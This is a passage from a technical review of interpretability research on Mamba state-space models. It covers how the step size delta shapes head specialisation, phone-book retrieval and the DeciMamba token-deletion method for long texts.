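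They also removed the shared heads and the unshared heads separately. The figures are increases in loss on WikiText-2, in nats, beyond the increase from removing an equal number of random heads:

| Heads removed | Number (1.3B / 2.7B) | After start, 1.3B | After start, 2.7B | Newlines, 1.3B | Newlines, 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start specialists | 251 / 254 | 0.81 | 1.70 | 1.76 | 6.79 |
| Second set | 251 / 254 | 3.22 | 2.40 | 8.24 | 7.34 |
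| Heads in both | 11 / 13 | 1.02 | 1.26 | 1.21 | 3.40 |
| Start specialists only | 240 / 241 | -1.11 | 0.82 | -1.29 | 6.58 |
| Second set only | 240 / 241 | 2.01 | -0.16 | 3.53 | 1.68 |

The two sets share 13 heads, about the average overlap between two random sets of 254 drawn from the model's roughly 5,100 heads. The two ways of choosing heads therefore agree no better than chance, yet both produce sets that pass the usual ablation test.

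The breakdown complicates the idea that the two sets are interchangeable. In the larger model, removing the 13 shared heads accounts for much of the damage after the start of a text, and removing the other 241 heads of the second set does no more harm than removing random ones. In the smaller model, removing the start specialists without the 11 shared heads does *less* harm than removing random heads. A few heads that both methods include may therefore be responsible for much of what looked like the effect of two separate large circuits. This explanation fails on newlines in the larger model, where removing only the 241 unshared start specialists raises the loss by 6.58 nats. The effects also aren't additive, so the heads must interact.

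A large delta at the start token is therefore a poor guide to which heads matter there. The second set contains hardly any of the start specialists, yet ablating it does at least as much damage as ablating the first. An ablation can show that a set of heads contributes to a prediction, but another set may contribute as much.

### Retrieving a hidden sentence

Jiang and Zhang tried the same output ablation on a task unrelated to text boundaries. The model had to find a piece of information hidden in about 1,000 tokens of other text, at one of three depths. Both large models succeeded in all 30 cases with the start specialists intact, but failed in all 30 when the researchers removed the specialists' output.

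| Units whose output was removed | Mamba-1 2.8B | Mamba-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Start specialists | 0% | 0% |
| Random units, same number | 100% | 100% |
| Other units with the largest softplus inputs, same number | 0% | 100% |

The last row is a stricter control. In each layer, the researchers removed the non-specialists whose softplus inputs had the largest average absolute value. In Mamba-2, retrieval still worked, so the collapse doesn't come just from removing heads with extreme values. In Mamba-1, retrieval failed completely, so start specialists aren't uniquely important for this task. Jiang and Zhang got similar results at 2,048 tokens, the models' training length.

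Jiang attributes the Mamba-1 result to a broader set of important channels. The sign of the softplus input may also matter, because an input of -6 counts as a large value but gives a step size of only 0.0025. Mamba-1's biases start between about -6.9 and -2.3, so if the measured inputs include the bias, the control may have picked out many of the channels with the smallest steps. These channels would tend to have the longest memories, and a model without them would be unlikely to retrieve anything from far back.

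Retrieval depends on the start specialists in both models, but these experiments removed the specialists' output without changing delta. The drop from 30 to 0 therefore can't show that the model needs a large step at the start token or at any other token. Yarden and colleagues' patching experiments do change delta during retrieval.

The 2.7-billion-parameter model still succeeded in 40% of cases without its dual heads, which made up over a third of all its heads. It failed every time without its start specialists, which made up a twentieth.

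### Does sharing a step size explain the difference?

Start specialists make up 29% of the channels in the largest Mamba-1 model and 5% of the heads in the largest Mamba-2 model. Jiang attributes the difference to Mamba-2's use of one step size for a whole head. In Mamba-1, one channel can take large steps at the start of a text while a neighboring channel takes them at newlines. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) states that each Mamba-2 head has only one set of weights and one bias for delta. In Jiang's account, a head that serves several purposes would therefore take large steps at several kinds of token and become a dual or generalist head instead of a specialist.

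This is plausible, though it somewhat overstates how independent Mamba-1's channels are. The model computes all their step sizes from the same short list of numbers, so the channels can't vary completely freely.

Another possible explanation is that any grouping of channels would have the same effect because it leaves fewer units. To check, Jiang divided the channels of Mamba-1 2.8B into random groups, averaged the softplus inputs in each group, and classified the groups as if they were heads. With groups of 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 channels, start specialists made up 29% to 30% of the groups, and dual groups made up 28% to 29%. Grouping alone didn't produce Mamba-2's shares of 5% start specialists and 35% dual heads.

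The stability of these shares may be a coincidence, because the figures for single channels and for groups of 64 need not be related. For single channels, 29% is the share of channels that pass for the start token alone. Averages over 64 random channels are close to the average for the whole layer, and Jiang notes that nearly all the groups in a layer then receive the same label. At that size, 29% mostly reflects the share of layers whose average passes for the start token alone.

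More importantly, the channels in a Mamba-2 head shared a step size during training, while those in a random group did not. Training could have put channels that work well with similar step sizes in the same head, or adapted B and x to the shared step. Averaging another model's channels after training can't reproduce that.

Jiang also compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of Transformers with similar numbers of heads per layer. Removing heads that attend strongly to the first token also raised Pythia's loss, by 0.59 to 2.22 nats more than removing random heads. But only 2% to 12% of Pythia's heads were dual, and removing them had almost no effect. Having few heads per layer therefore doesn't by itself lead to many dual heads. The comparison is only approximate, because the labels for Pythia come from attention weights and a different threshold.

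Jiang acknowledges that the controls don't separate the effect of the shared step size from those of head size, state size or training data. Two other differences remain. Mamba-2 computes delta before the short convolution instead of after it, so a head can't use the preceding few tokens as directly to recognize a boundary. It also has the additional normalization after the output gate, which could change what the model learns to do with each head. A direct test would take two models that are identical except that one gives every channel its own step size, train them on the same data and compare their shares of specialists.

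## Changing the step sizes of ten tokens in a phone-book search

Yarden and colleagues tested whether retrieval depends on a head's step sizes, which removing the head's output can't show. Their prompts name a person, list names with phone numbers, and then ask for that person's number. They changed the step sizes only at the number's ten digits, the tokens the model had to remember, and could raise accuracy to nearly 100% or lower it to nearly zero.

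### Why the name comes before the list

Researchers usually attribute Mamba's weakness at retrieval to the fixed size of its state. If the question comes after a phone book, the model has to remember every entry, because the question could be about any of them, but it only has to remember one entry if the question comes first.

In *Just read twice*, Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024) made this argument precise by relating recall to set disjointness, the problem of deciding whether two sets share an element. A program that reads the sets one item at a time must store the whole first set before it can compare the two, so the memory it needs grows with the size of that set. The first set contains one name if the question comes first, but may contain 150 if a phone book does.

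Ten random digits amount to about 33 bits of information. Each layer of the larger model that Yarden and colleagues studied has over a million numbers in its state, so a lack of space can't explain why the model fails to keep one phone number.

Mamba models do poorly even when the name comes first. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) compared Mamba, Mamba-2 and Transformer models with about eight billion parameters each. When the question came last, the Transformer found almost every number in phone books of up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training sequences, while both Mamba models began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens. Giving the name first helped the Mamba models, but their accuracy still fell well before 4,096 tokens and stayed below the Transformer's.

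Yarden and colleagues built their test on this version of the task. Each prompt begins with an instruction and two example entries that aren't in the phone book. It then names one person twice and tells the model to memorize that person's number. The phone book follows, with a random name and ten random digits on each line, and the prompt ends by asking for the number again. The named person's entry is the target, and the others are distractors.

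Yarden and colleagues ran the test on two Mamba-2 models. The first, which they call Nvidia-Mamba, comes from Waleffe and colleagues' study and has eight billion parameters and 56 layers. The second, Codestral Mamba, has 7.3 billion parameters and 64 layers. Mistral AI tuned it to follow instructions and write code and, according to the company's *Codestral Mamba*, tested it on retrieval from up to 256,000 tokens. Codestral Mamba did better on the phone books, so Yarden and colleagues gave it longer ones, with 400 entries in most experiments compared with 150 for Nvidia-Mamba.

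An entry takes at least 14 tokens because each digit is a separate token in both models. A list of 150 entries therefore has more than 2,000 tokens, but it probably still fits within the 4,096 tokens of Nvidia-Mamba's training sequences. If so, Nvidia-Mamba's failures aren't simply due to texts longer than those in its training.

### One added word

For every prompt, Yarden and colleagues made a second version that adds only the word "target" before the correct entry. This word, the flag, makes the prompt at most two tokens longer. The name, the list, the question and the amount the model has to remember stay the same.

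They tested 500 prompts at each list length, in steps of 20 entries, up to 200 entries for Nvidia-Mamba and 500 for Codestral Mamba. An answer counted only if all ten digits were right. Accuracy fell steadily as the lists grew, but it fell much less with the flag than without it. On long lists, the flag more than doubled Nvidia-Mamba's accuracy.

Scoring by whole numbers makes the effect look larger than scoring by digits would. If a model gets each digit right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole number right only 35% of the time. Raising per-digit accuracy to 97.5% would raise whole-number accuracy to 78%. Waleffe and colleagues found that when their Mamba models gave a wrong number, it usually shared several digits with the right one, in the right places. So the model without the flag may have stored the target number a little too weakly rather than missed it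 altogether.

#### The state after the target entry

If the flag helps the model store the number, the number should be easier to read from the state afterwards. To test this, Yarden and colleagues generated 15,000 prompts in which they replaced each phone number with one of 20 professions, so that a simple classifier could choose among a fixed set of answers. For each layer, they trained a probe to identify the target person's profession from the state at various points later in the list.

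The probes did better with the flag and began to succeed in earlier layers. Yarden and colleagues conclude that the model fails without the flag because it stores the information badly, not because it can't read it out at the end.

The probes support the first half of this conclusion better than the second. They show that the two versions store information differently, but the versions might also differ in how they read the state. A linear probe also detects only what a weighted sum of the state's entries can reveal, and the model may read the state in some other way. The later experiments on delta are stronger evidence for storage, because they change only what happens while the model processes the target number.

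#### The step sizes at the digits

Yarden and colleagues then compared delta at the digits of the target number with delta at the digits of the distractors, averaging over all heads in a layer and over 500 prompts. They used W x_t, the token-dependent part of the step size before the layer adds the bias and applies the softplus, because averaging after the softplus distorted the results.

The difference between target and distractors was larger with the flag and appeared in earlier layers. Since W x_t leaves out the bias, the difference must come from selection, not from a head's usual step size.

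However, the average doesn't show how much more strongly the model writes the target. If W x_t rises by 1 in a head with a bias of -4.6, the step size grows from 0.010 to 0.027, nearly three times as large. The same rise in a head whose softplus input is usually 2 increases the step size only from 2.1 to 3.0. The comparison is also a correlation, since the flag changes B, C and the values that the layer writes as well, and any of these could have improved the accuracy.

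### Swapping delta between the two prompts

To isolate delta, Yarden and colleagues ran both versions of 500 prompts and copied the step sizes at the target number's ten digits from one run into the other, in every layer and head. The receiving run still computed its own B, C and x.

| Prompt | Delta at the ten target digits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without flag | Its own | Low on long lists |
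| With flag | Its own | Much higher |
| Without flag | Copied from the run with the flag | Nearly as high as with the flag |
| With flag | Copied from the run without the flag | As low as without the flag |
| Without flag | Its own, multiplied by a number above 1 | Nearly perfect |
| Without flag | Its own, multiplied by a number below 1 | Near zero |

The third row tests whether the flagged step sizes are sufficient for the higher accuracy, and the fourth tests whether they are necessary. A component can pass one test and fail the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). For example, if either of two components can do a job alone, repairing one restores the behavior, but breaking one does no harm because the other still works.

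This helps separate the effect of delta from that of B. When the flagged run received the worse step sizes, its accuracy fell to the level of the run without the flag, even though it kept any improvement the flag had made to B. If that improvement alone had been enough for the model to store the number, the run should have stayed accurate. The flag's other effects at these ten tokens therefore seem to do little good unless delta changes too.

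Swapping step sizes also avoids the unfamiliar values that an ablation can introduce, because the model produced the inserted values while reading almost the same text.

Nvidia-Mamba has 128 heads in each of its 56 layers, and each head has its own step size for every token, so Yarden and colleagues replaced 71,680 step sizes per prompt when they changed ten tokens. They didn't identify which heads matter, so the experiment shows that delta as a whole controls retrieval in this task, but not whether a few heads account for most of the effect.

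The result looks very different from Jiang and Zhang's, in which altering delta in selected Mamba-2 heads moved the loss by at most 0.16 nats. But they altered a small share of the heads and measured predictions near text boundaries, while Yarden and colleagues changed every head at exactly the tokens that determine the answer. Delta can matter a great deal for storing a phone number even if it matters very little for predicting the first words of an article.

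### Multiplying delta by a constant

In another experiment, Yarden and colleagues multiplied the step sizes at the target digits instead of replacing them. They used the prompts without the flag and relied on the known right answer to choose the digits. In describing the method, they say only that the factors were above or below 1.

Boosting delta raised accuracy to nearly 100%, higher than the flag did. So the model can store one number among 150 or 400 entries and read it out correctly if the step sizes at the number are large enough. This is strong evidence that the state is not too small for the task.

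The near-zero accuracy under damping is less informative. If delta is close enough to 0 at a digit, no layer writes that digit into its state, so the model can't recall it hundreds of tokens later. This would happen in any Mamba model, however well it selects tokens. A large drop after mild damping would be more interesting, but whether the damping was mild depends on the factor used.

#### Writing more or erasing more

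A larger delta writes the target number more strongly and erases more of what came before it. Either effect could help, since the erased content includes the distractors above the target. The equations suggest that the stronger writing matters more, at least for moderate factors.

Suppose the target is halfway down a list of 150 entries. At least 1,000 tokens follow it, and each of them multiplies the stored number by another retention factor. For even 5% of the number to survive 1,000 tokens, delta times the size of A can average no more than 0.003 per token. Most tokens in the list are digits, so this limit also describes a typical digit. The table shows what boosting would do in a head at this limit, if the target digits start with the same typical step size:

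| Factor | Older content left after the ten digits | Strength of the first digit after the ten digits | Strength of the last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 86% | 4.5 | 5 |
| 20 | 55% | 12 | 20 |
| 100 | 5% | 6.9 | 100 |

The strengths are relative to those without boosting. With a factor of 5, the head writes the number about five times as strongly and still keeps 86% of its older content. Erasing becomes important only at much larger factors, where it also harms the number itself because each digit erases part of the digits before it. Heads with faster decay would lose more of their older content, but they couldn't carry the number to the end of the list anyway.

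Erasing earlier tokens also does unusually little harm in this task. The prompt repeats the name after the list, so the model can answer without anything it read before the target entry. If it had to recall two people's numbers, a large boost to the step size at the second could erase the first.

#### Whether the model still looks up the name

Boosting may also make the lookup unnecessary. If the state contains one number much more strongly than the others, the model could give that number without using the name. Boosting a distractor's digits would test this. If the model then gave the distractor's number, the boost would be determining the answer. If the model still gave the right number, or none, it would be matching the name at the end.

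In either case, the experiment shows that delta can control retrieval, but not that the model normally retrieves numbers by taking larger steps at them. As Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a successful intervention on a component doesn't establish that the component is *the* mechanism behind the behavior.

The swaps are closer to the model's normal operation than the boosts, because they use step sizes that the model itself produces. They show that the flag helps through delta, but not how the model finds a number when it succeeds without a flag. Comparing successful and failed prompts without the flag, and swapping delta between them, would address this more directly.

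### How late relevance reaches delta

Yarden and colleagues argue that the model doesn't take larger steps at the target, even if they would solve the problem, because the information about which entry matters becomes available too late. The vector for a digit in the middle of the list initially represents only the digit. Lower layers have to add the information that the digit belongs to the right person before delta can respond to it.

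They traced this information with two sets of probes. They trained both sets on 400 prompts and tested them on another 100 to distinguish the last digit of the target number from the last digits of the distractors. The first set read the token's vector at each layer, and the second read that layer's 128 step sizes.

| Information the probe reads | With flag | Without flag |
|---|---|---|
| Token's vector | Clear after one or two layers | Levels off after nearly ten layers |
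| Step sizes | Rises over roughly ten further layers | Starts later, then also rises over roughly ten layers |

Yarden and colleagues scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random target above a random distractor. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In a list with 149 distractors, even an AUC of 0.99 means about 1.5 distractors rank above the target on average, so a high score doesn't guarantee that delta picks out a single entry.

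#### Which layers benefit from better step sizes

The probes show when the information is present, but not when the model needs it. To find that out, Yarden and colleagues repeated the swap, copying the flagged step sizes into the first layer only, then into the first two, and so on until they had covered the whole model.

Accuracy rose slightly over a continuous range of early and middle layers, and hardly at all after that. In the earlier part of this range, probes could already identify the target from the token's vector but not yet reliably from the step sizes. Yarden and colleagues conclude that some layers that need to write the number strongly write it before their step sizes reflect its relevance.

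They also copied the whole vector of each target digit instead of delta alone. This corrects B, C and x as well, but accuracy followed almost the same curve, so poor step sizes seem to account for most of the problem within these layers. The comparison is limited, though, because copying delta alone already brings accuracy close to that of the flagged prompt, which leaves little room for the other corrections to improve it.

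The order of the swaps also affects where the gains appear. Yarden and colleagues always started from the first layer, so accuracy had already reached the flagged level before they got to the later layers. Better step sizes in those layers could no longer raise it, even if they would have been enough on their own. Starting from the last layer and working backwards would test this. If the late layers alone restored accuracy, the early layers would be less critical than the original order suggests.

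#### Distance or comparison

Yarden and colleagues attribute the slower rise without the flag to the long distance between the name at the start and the target entry. But without the flag, the model also has to compare each name in the list with the name in the question and then pass the result on to the digits, instead of only recognizing the word "target" a few tokens back. The comparison itself may take several layers, even over a short distance.

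Testing very short lists would help separate these explanations. If relevance still took about ten layers to appear when the question was only a few lines above the target, the comparison would explain the delay. If it appeared much sooner, distance would be the better explanation.

The architecture doesn't seem to require ten layers for either. In principle, one layer could read the state at a name in the list and detect that the same name occurred in the question. The next layer could carry this result from the name to the digits, and the layer after that could use it to compute delta. Names of several tokens might need another layer or so. The flag needs only one layer to reach the digits, which fits the one or two layers found with the probes. The longer delay without the flag is therefore more likely to come from what the model has learned than from the minimum depth the task requires.

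#### The gap between the vector and the step sizes

We should expect some delay between the token's vector and delta, because the layer computes delta from that vector. A linear probe of the vector's 4,096 numbers could recover nearly everything that a linear probe of the 128 step sizes could, so information can hardly appear in the step sizes first.

The length of the delay is more informative. When a linear probe can identify the target from a layer's input, some weighted sum of that input separates the target from the distractors. The layer computes delta from the same kind of weighted sum, so with different weights, at least one of its heads could have taken larger steps at the target. With the weights it learned, the layer made little use of this information.

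Better weights may still be hard to learn, because Yarden and colleagues fitted their probes to phone books, while the model's weights have to work for every kind of text. The direction that marks a relevant phone number may mean something else in a novel or a computer program. Yarden and colleagues rely on the swaps for their causal claims, but they also need the probes to explain timing, because only the probes show when information about relevance becomes available.

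### Training or design

Yarden and colleagues suggest two causes for the late response but tested neither. The first is that training may do little to teach a model to adjust its step sizes to a question from hundreds of tokens earlier, because most next-token predictions depend on nearby text.

Experiments on linear-attention models support this. These models also keep a fixed-size state and update it at every token. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) found that only 1.7% of the tokens in their sample of web text completed a rare word pair from earlier in the same text. Recall should be especially useful for these tokens.

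In the last 20% of training, they then repeated sentences within the training texts and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from a longer context. These changes brought the models' loss on distant rare pairs down to that of a Transformer with standard training, but made general language modeling slightly worse. The architecture, the size of the state and the amount of training data stayed the same.

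Lindqvist and Orvieto also trained single layers on recall alone. One retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a context of 16,000 tokens. They estimate that it stored roughly one pair per 36 numbers in its state, which would make the state about an eighth the size of a layer's state in Nvidia-Mamba. This suggests that models of this general kind can recall much more than they learn to in ordinary training, even when the question comes last.

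They didn't test Mamba-2 or measure how the changed training affected the models' gates, so the improvement may have come from better keys or better reading of the state. Training a Mamba-2 model the same way and repeating Yarden and colleagues' probes would show whether relevance reaches delta in earlier layers. Waleffe and colleagues had already suggested that fine-tuning on phone books would improve their Mamba models' accuracy.

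The other suggested cause is that the gate, by design, can't use the layer's own state, even if that state contains the name from the question. Yarden and colleagues propose trying other inputs to the gate and point to *Context-Selective State Space Models* (Zattra, Baggio and colleagues, 2025), whose model computes its step sizes from the state before the current token.

In Zattra and colleagues' design, each entry of the state has its own step size, which depends on that entry's previous value and not directly on the current token. In a phone-book search, the gate could respond within the same layer if the right name changed the state in a way that increased the step sizes at the digits after it. But the design would lose the direct response to the current token that lets Mamba skip a filler word immediately. It would also prevent Mamba's usual method of processing training tokens in parallel,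 because each step size would depend on the state before it.

The evidence so far suggests that training is at least part of the explanation. The design can explain why delta can't respond to a token's relevance until that relevance is in the token's vector, but it explains less well why delta responds only several layers after a linear probe can read relevance from that vector.

#### Beyond phone books

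The phone-book test is artificial, with random digits and exactly one relevant line. Yarden and colleagues reply that they needed such a controlled task to compare tokens in detail, and that looking up a value by its key is a minimum requirement for long-context memory. A model that can't find one marked name will probably struggle with harder searches, so the failure is worth taking seriously. But this gives less reason to expect the same explanation to hold elsewhere. In ordinary text, many passages are partly relevant, and a strong write for one may make the model forget another. Heimersheim and Nanda likewise caution that patching results apply only to the kinds of prompts tested.

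Arora and colleagues found some evidence that the order of question and text also matters for natural documents. They gave models a document and a question, then repeated both before asking for the answer, so the models had already seen the question when they read the document the second time. For the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model, average accuracy on six tasks rose from 48.9% to 58.8%. Some of the gain may come from reading the document twice, and we can't tell from the scores whether the step sizes changed on the second reading.

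Yarden and colleagues expect similar delays in Mamba-3, whose gates also depend on the current token. They couldn't check this, because the available Mamba-3 models were too small to do the task reliably.

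## Why distant tokens fade, and deleting tokens with small steps

The phone books in Yarden and colleagues' test of Nvidia-Mamba were probably no longer than the model's training texts. Longer texts also make older content fade more, because each extra token adds its step size to the sum that erases that content. Ben-Kish and colleagues measured this fading in *DeciMamba* and reduced it by deleting the tokens with the smallest step sizes. The paper was released in 2024 and published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They tested Mamba-1 models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on sequences of about 2,000 tokens, so the figures may not hold for newer or larger models.

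### A layer as a table of weights

A Mamba layer updates its state one token at a time. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, rewrote the same computation as a table with a row and a column for every token. The number in row i and column j is the factor by which the value of token j enters the output at token i:

    weight(i, j) = C_i exp(A (delta_(j+1) + ... + delta_i)) delta_j B_j

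The exponential in the middle is the survival formula. If the state has several entries, the weight is the sum of these products, one per entry. Later tokens can't affect earlier outputs, so the weight is 0 when j is greater than i. The connections that Endy and colleagues blocked and the first-token weights that Nguyen and colleagues measured are entries in such tables.

Ali and colleagues compare the table to the attention weights of a Transformer. Unlike a Transformer's weights, Mamba's can be negative and have no fixed sum, so the weights of distant tokens can fade without other weights having to grow. Each Mamba-1 channel also has its own table. All the channels in a layer share B and C, so their tables differ only through delta and A.

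### Mamba Mean Distance

Ben-Kish and colleagues used the table to measure how far back a layer reaches. They took the last row, which holds the weights of all tokens in the output at the last token, and ignored the signs. Dividing each weight by the row's total gives shares that add up to 1. Mamba Mean Distance is the average distance to earlier tokens, weighted by these shares:

    mean distance = sum of |weight(L, j)| (L - j) / sum of |weight(L, j)|

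Here L is the number of tokens, and both sums run over j from 1 to L. For example, with A = -1, B = C = 1 and three tokens with step sizes 0.01, 0.01 and 2, the last token has nearly all the weight, and the mean distance is 0.002 tokens. If the large step comes first, the mean distance is 1.98 tokens, close to the maximum of 2. If all tokens in a text had equal weight, the mean distance would be about half the length of the text.

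Because the shares always add up to 1, the measure can't distinguish a channel with strong weights from one whose weights are all tiny. It also leaves out the values x_j, so a token can have a large weight and still contribute little.

Ben-Kish and colleagues trained 80-million-parameter models on Wikipedia articles, using different text lengths, and averaged the measure over all channels and layers on 100 test texts. The mean distance grew more slowly than the length of the test text, so the models used a smaller share of longer inputs.

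A shrinking share isn't necessarily a fault, because a model that needs only the last few hundred tokens to predict the next word will use a smaller fraction of a longer text however good its memory is. Passkey retrieval is a clearer test because it requires distant tokens. Ben-Kish and colleagues trained a 130-million-parameter model to retrieve passkeys from 2,000 tokens. On texts of that length, layer 17 gave weight to tokens throughout the text, but on texts of 16,000 tokens, the last rows of its table gave almost no weight to the beginning. The researchers call this a limited effective receptive field.

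### How small steps add up

An invented example illustrates the cause. Suppose a state entry has A = -1, and a text contains 2,000 content tokens with a step size of 0.001 and 14,000 filler tokens with a step size of 0.0005:

| Tokens in the text | Sum of step sizes | Share of the first token's write left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 content tokens | 2 | 13.5% |
| 2,000 content and 14,000 filler tokens | 9 | 0.01% |

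Each filler token erases half as much as a content token, but there are seven times as many filler tokens, so together they cause most of the forgetting. The layer correctly gives the filler less weight but still loses the first token.

In their conference slides, Ben-Kish and colleagues say that the length of the training texts limits how large this sum gets in training, and that the decay rate A is not trained to handle larger sums. The problem could therefore lie with either delta or A, and *Mamba Modulation* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to A.

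Ben-Kish and colleagues also added up the step sizes in each layer for texts of different lengths, averaging over channels. In most layers, the sum was already large for short texts and grew in proportion to length. These layers work on nearby tokens, so fast forgetting doesn't hurt them. In layers 16 and 17 of the 130-million-parameter model, which draw on the most distant tokens, the sum started small and grew much faster, at a rate they describe as exponential.

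If the average step stayed the same throughout a text, the sum would grow in proportion to the number of tokens, so faster growth means that the average step gets larger in longer texts. Yamamoto and colleagues instead found that steps in the same two layers shrank as a story went on, but their stories had only about 1,000 words, well within the training length. Both findings can be right if the steps begin to grow only in longer texts. Such texts would then harm these layers in two ways, through more tokens and through larger steps.

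### The deletion procedure

DeciMamba shortens the text inside the model. A layer that deletes tokens works as follows:

1. It computes B, C and delta for every token, as usual.
2. It averages each token's delta over all channels, which gives the token's score.
3. It keeps the tokens with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, and drops the rest.
4. It updates the state using only the remaining tokens and passes the shorter sequence to the next layer.

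When DeciMamba drops a token, the effect on that layer's state is the same as setting the token's delta to 0 in every channel. But the token also loses the paths that bypass the state, and it is missing from all later layers, where the short convolution then mixes tokens that used to be far apart. Because the score is an average, DeciMamba may drop a token that has a large step in a few channels.

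Ben-Kish and colleagues set the number of kept tokens close to the training length. They assume that a long text has more filler than a training text, but not a greater number of important tokens. This is reasonable for a passkey hidden in irrelevant prose, but not for a phone book when the question comes at the end, since the question might be about any entry.

Later layers can delete more tokens. For passkey retrieval, the number of tokens kept started at 2,000 and halved at each of nine layers, with a minimum of 20, so a text of 128,000 tokens shrank to about 20 by the last of them. The first deletion evidently contributes most to retrieval, and the repeated halving mainly saves computation. When Ben-Kish and colleagues kept the number at 2,000 in all nine layers, the model retrieved every passkey, compared with 97.5% when the number halved.

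The method deletes tokens in the layers with the highest Mamba Mean Distance, on the reasoning that layers with a short reach don't need it. It does this only while the model processes the prompt, when all the scores are available for comparison. Deleting tokens during answer generation as well changed the score on a long-report summarization task only slightly, from 14.9 to 14.7.

The settings varied between experiments. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, deletion began at layer 22 for predicting the text of books and at layer 28 for a set of question-answering and other tasks. *LongMamba* criticizes this task-by-task tuning and instead filters tokens separately in each channel.

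### Results on long texts

To test passkey retrieval, Ben-Kish and colleagues hid a five-digit code in Wikipedia text and trained two versions of the 130-million-parameter model, one with deletion and one without, on texts of 2,000 tokens. The version without deletion found the code every time in texts of up to 8,000 tokens, in 80% of cases at 16,000, and never at 32,000 or beyond. The version with deletion found it every time up to 128,000 tokens. Each figure is based on only five positions of the code in the text, but a difference between 0% and 100% at three lengths is unlikely to be due to chance.

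In the document retrieval test, the model had to give the number of the document that answers a question. Ben-Kish and colleagues trained both versions on sets of 11 documents, about 2,200 tokens in total, and averaged the results over three training runs:

| Documents in the test | Accuracy without deletion | Accuracy with deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68.3% | 67.7% |
| 40 | 64.7% | 68.7% |
| 60 | 45.3% | 65.3% |
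| 80 | 24.7% | 49.7% |
| 100 | 5.7% | 37.0% |
| 160 | 0.3% | 5.3% |

Deleting tokens makes no difference near the training length and helps most at several times that length, as expected if it counteracts excessive forgetting. Performance still declines on longer inputs, but more slowly. The test also repeated the question before every document, so the model could judge each document's relevance from nearby text. This is easier than Yarden and colleagues' phone-book search, where the name was far from most entries.

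The models in both of these tests were trained with deletion switched on, which may have taught them to take larger steps at the tokens they needed to keep. Ben-Kish and colleagues tested deletion without such training on LongBench, a collection of question-answering, summarizing, coding and other tasks with long inputs. They used an instruction-tuned version of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. With deletion, its scores rose on 13 of 16 tasks, fell on two and stayed the same on one. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the score rose from 3.9 to 12.6.

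The average over the 16 tasks rose from about 5.9 to 8.3 out of 100, so the model remained poor at most of them. Ben-Kish and colleagues set the number of tokens to keep at 2,000 to 2,800, depending on the task. If they chose that number by its score on the same task, the gains are somewhat too high.

Deletion also saves time. The 130-million-parameter model processed 128,000 tokens in 1.08 seconds instead of 2.12, because the second half of its layers received far fewer tokens.

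### How much the choice of tokens matters

Shortening the text reduces forgetting no matter which tokens the layer drops, so these gains alone don't show that delta picks out the important ones. To test whether it does, Ben-Kish and colleagues compared three ways of selecting 8,000 tokens at layer 12 of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, without further training. They measured perplexity on the last 100 tokens of each passage from PG-19, a collection of books.

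Selecting by delta worked best. Selecting the tokens whose vectors had the largest norm (overall size) gave a similar curve but somewhat higher perplexity. Random selection distorted the text badly, yet in long passages the model still predicted better with it than with the full text.

The example with filler shows how random deletion can help. If a random 2,000 of the 16,000 tokens are kept, their step sizes add up to about 1.1, and 32% of the first token's write survives. Keeping the 2,000 tokens with the largest steps raises the sum to 2, and only 13.5% survives. Selecting by step size preserves older content less well than random selection because it keeps the tokens that erase the most. It makes up for this by being more likely to keep the tokens worth remembering. Under random selection, the first token would have only a one-in-eight chance of being kept.

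However, perplexity is a weak test of whether the model uses distant text. On PG-19, the 1.4-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 10.3 with 2,000 tokens of context. With 20,000 tokens, its perplexity was over 100 without deletion and 18.3 with deletion. With 80,000 tokens and deletion, it was 29.3. Deletion prevented a collapse, but predictions still got worse with more text. Using only the last 2,000 tokens would presumably have kept perplexity near 10.3.

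Passkey retrieval is stronger evidence for delta. At 128,000 tokens, the first deleting layer keeps about one token in 64, so random selection would almost certainly lose part of a five-digit code. The model succeeded at every position tested, so the tokens that carried the code must have ranked near the top by average delta. But a code in the middle of an encyclopedia article may stand out only because it is unusual there. In a phone book, where every line contains digits, the filter would work only if delta reflected which number the question asks for.

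### The step sizes that mark the passkey

Ben-Kish and colleagues also recorded delta in every channel of layer 16 while the 130-million-parameter model read passkey texts without deletion. The step sizes clearly marked the position of the code within about the first 10,000 tokens but became noisy beyond that. Ben-Kish and colleagues suggest that too little information from earlier text may be getting through. The filter therefore depends on a signal that degrades in the long texts where the model needs the filter most.

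A layer doesn't use its own state to compute its step sizes, so the noise in layer 16 must come from the layers below it. DeciMamba deletes tokens a few layers earlier, which shortens the text for some of those lower layers and may keep the signal in layer 16 cleaner. This can't help the first layer that deletes tokens, because that layer has to score the full text, but its step sizes were evidently still reliable enough for the passkey task.

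This may be why the starting layer matters. When deletion began at layer 8, passkey retrieval failed completely. Layer 12 gave the best results, and with later starts performance fell back towards the ordinary model's. Ben-Kish and colleagues suggest that in early layers the vectors don't yet represent the tokens' meaning well enough, and nearly all tokens have fairly large steps. If deletion starts later, some of the layers that handle distant information have already processed the full text.

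#### The same layers as in the reading-time study

Yamamoto and colleagues, who also singled out layers 16 and 17 of this model, number its 24 layers from 0 to 23. Ben-Kish and colleagues seem to do the same, since they call layers 21 to 23 the final ones.

Their layer numbering isn't fully consistent, though. The paper places the step sizes that mark the passkey in layer 16, while the slides label a similar plot as layer 17. Deletion for passkey retrieval starts at layer 12 in one place and layer 13 in another. Counting layers from 0 in some places and from 1 in others would explain both differences. Even if the numbers are off by one, the two studies overlap in at least one layer.

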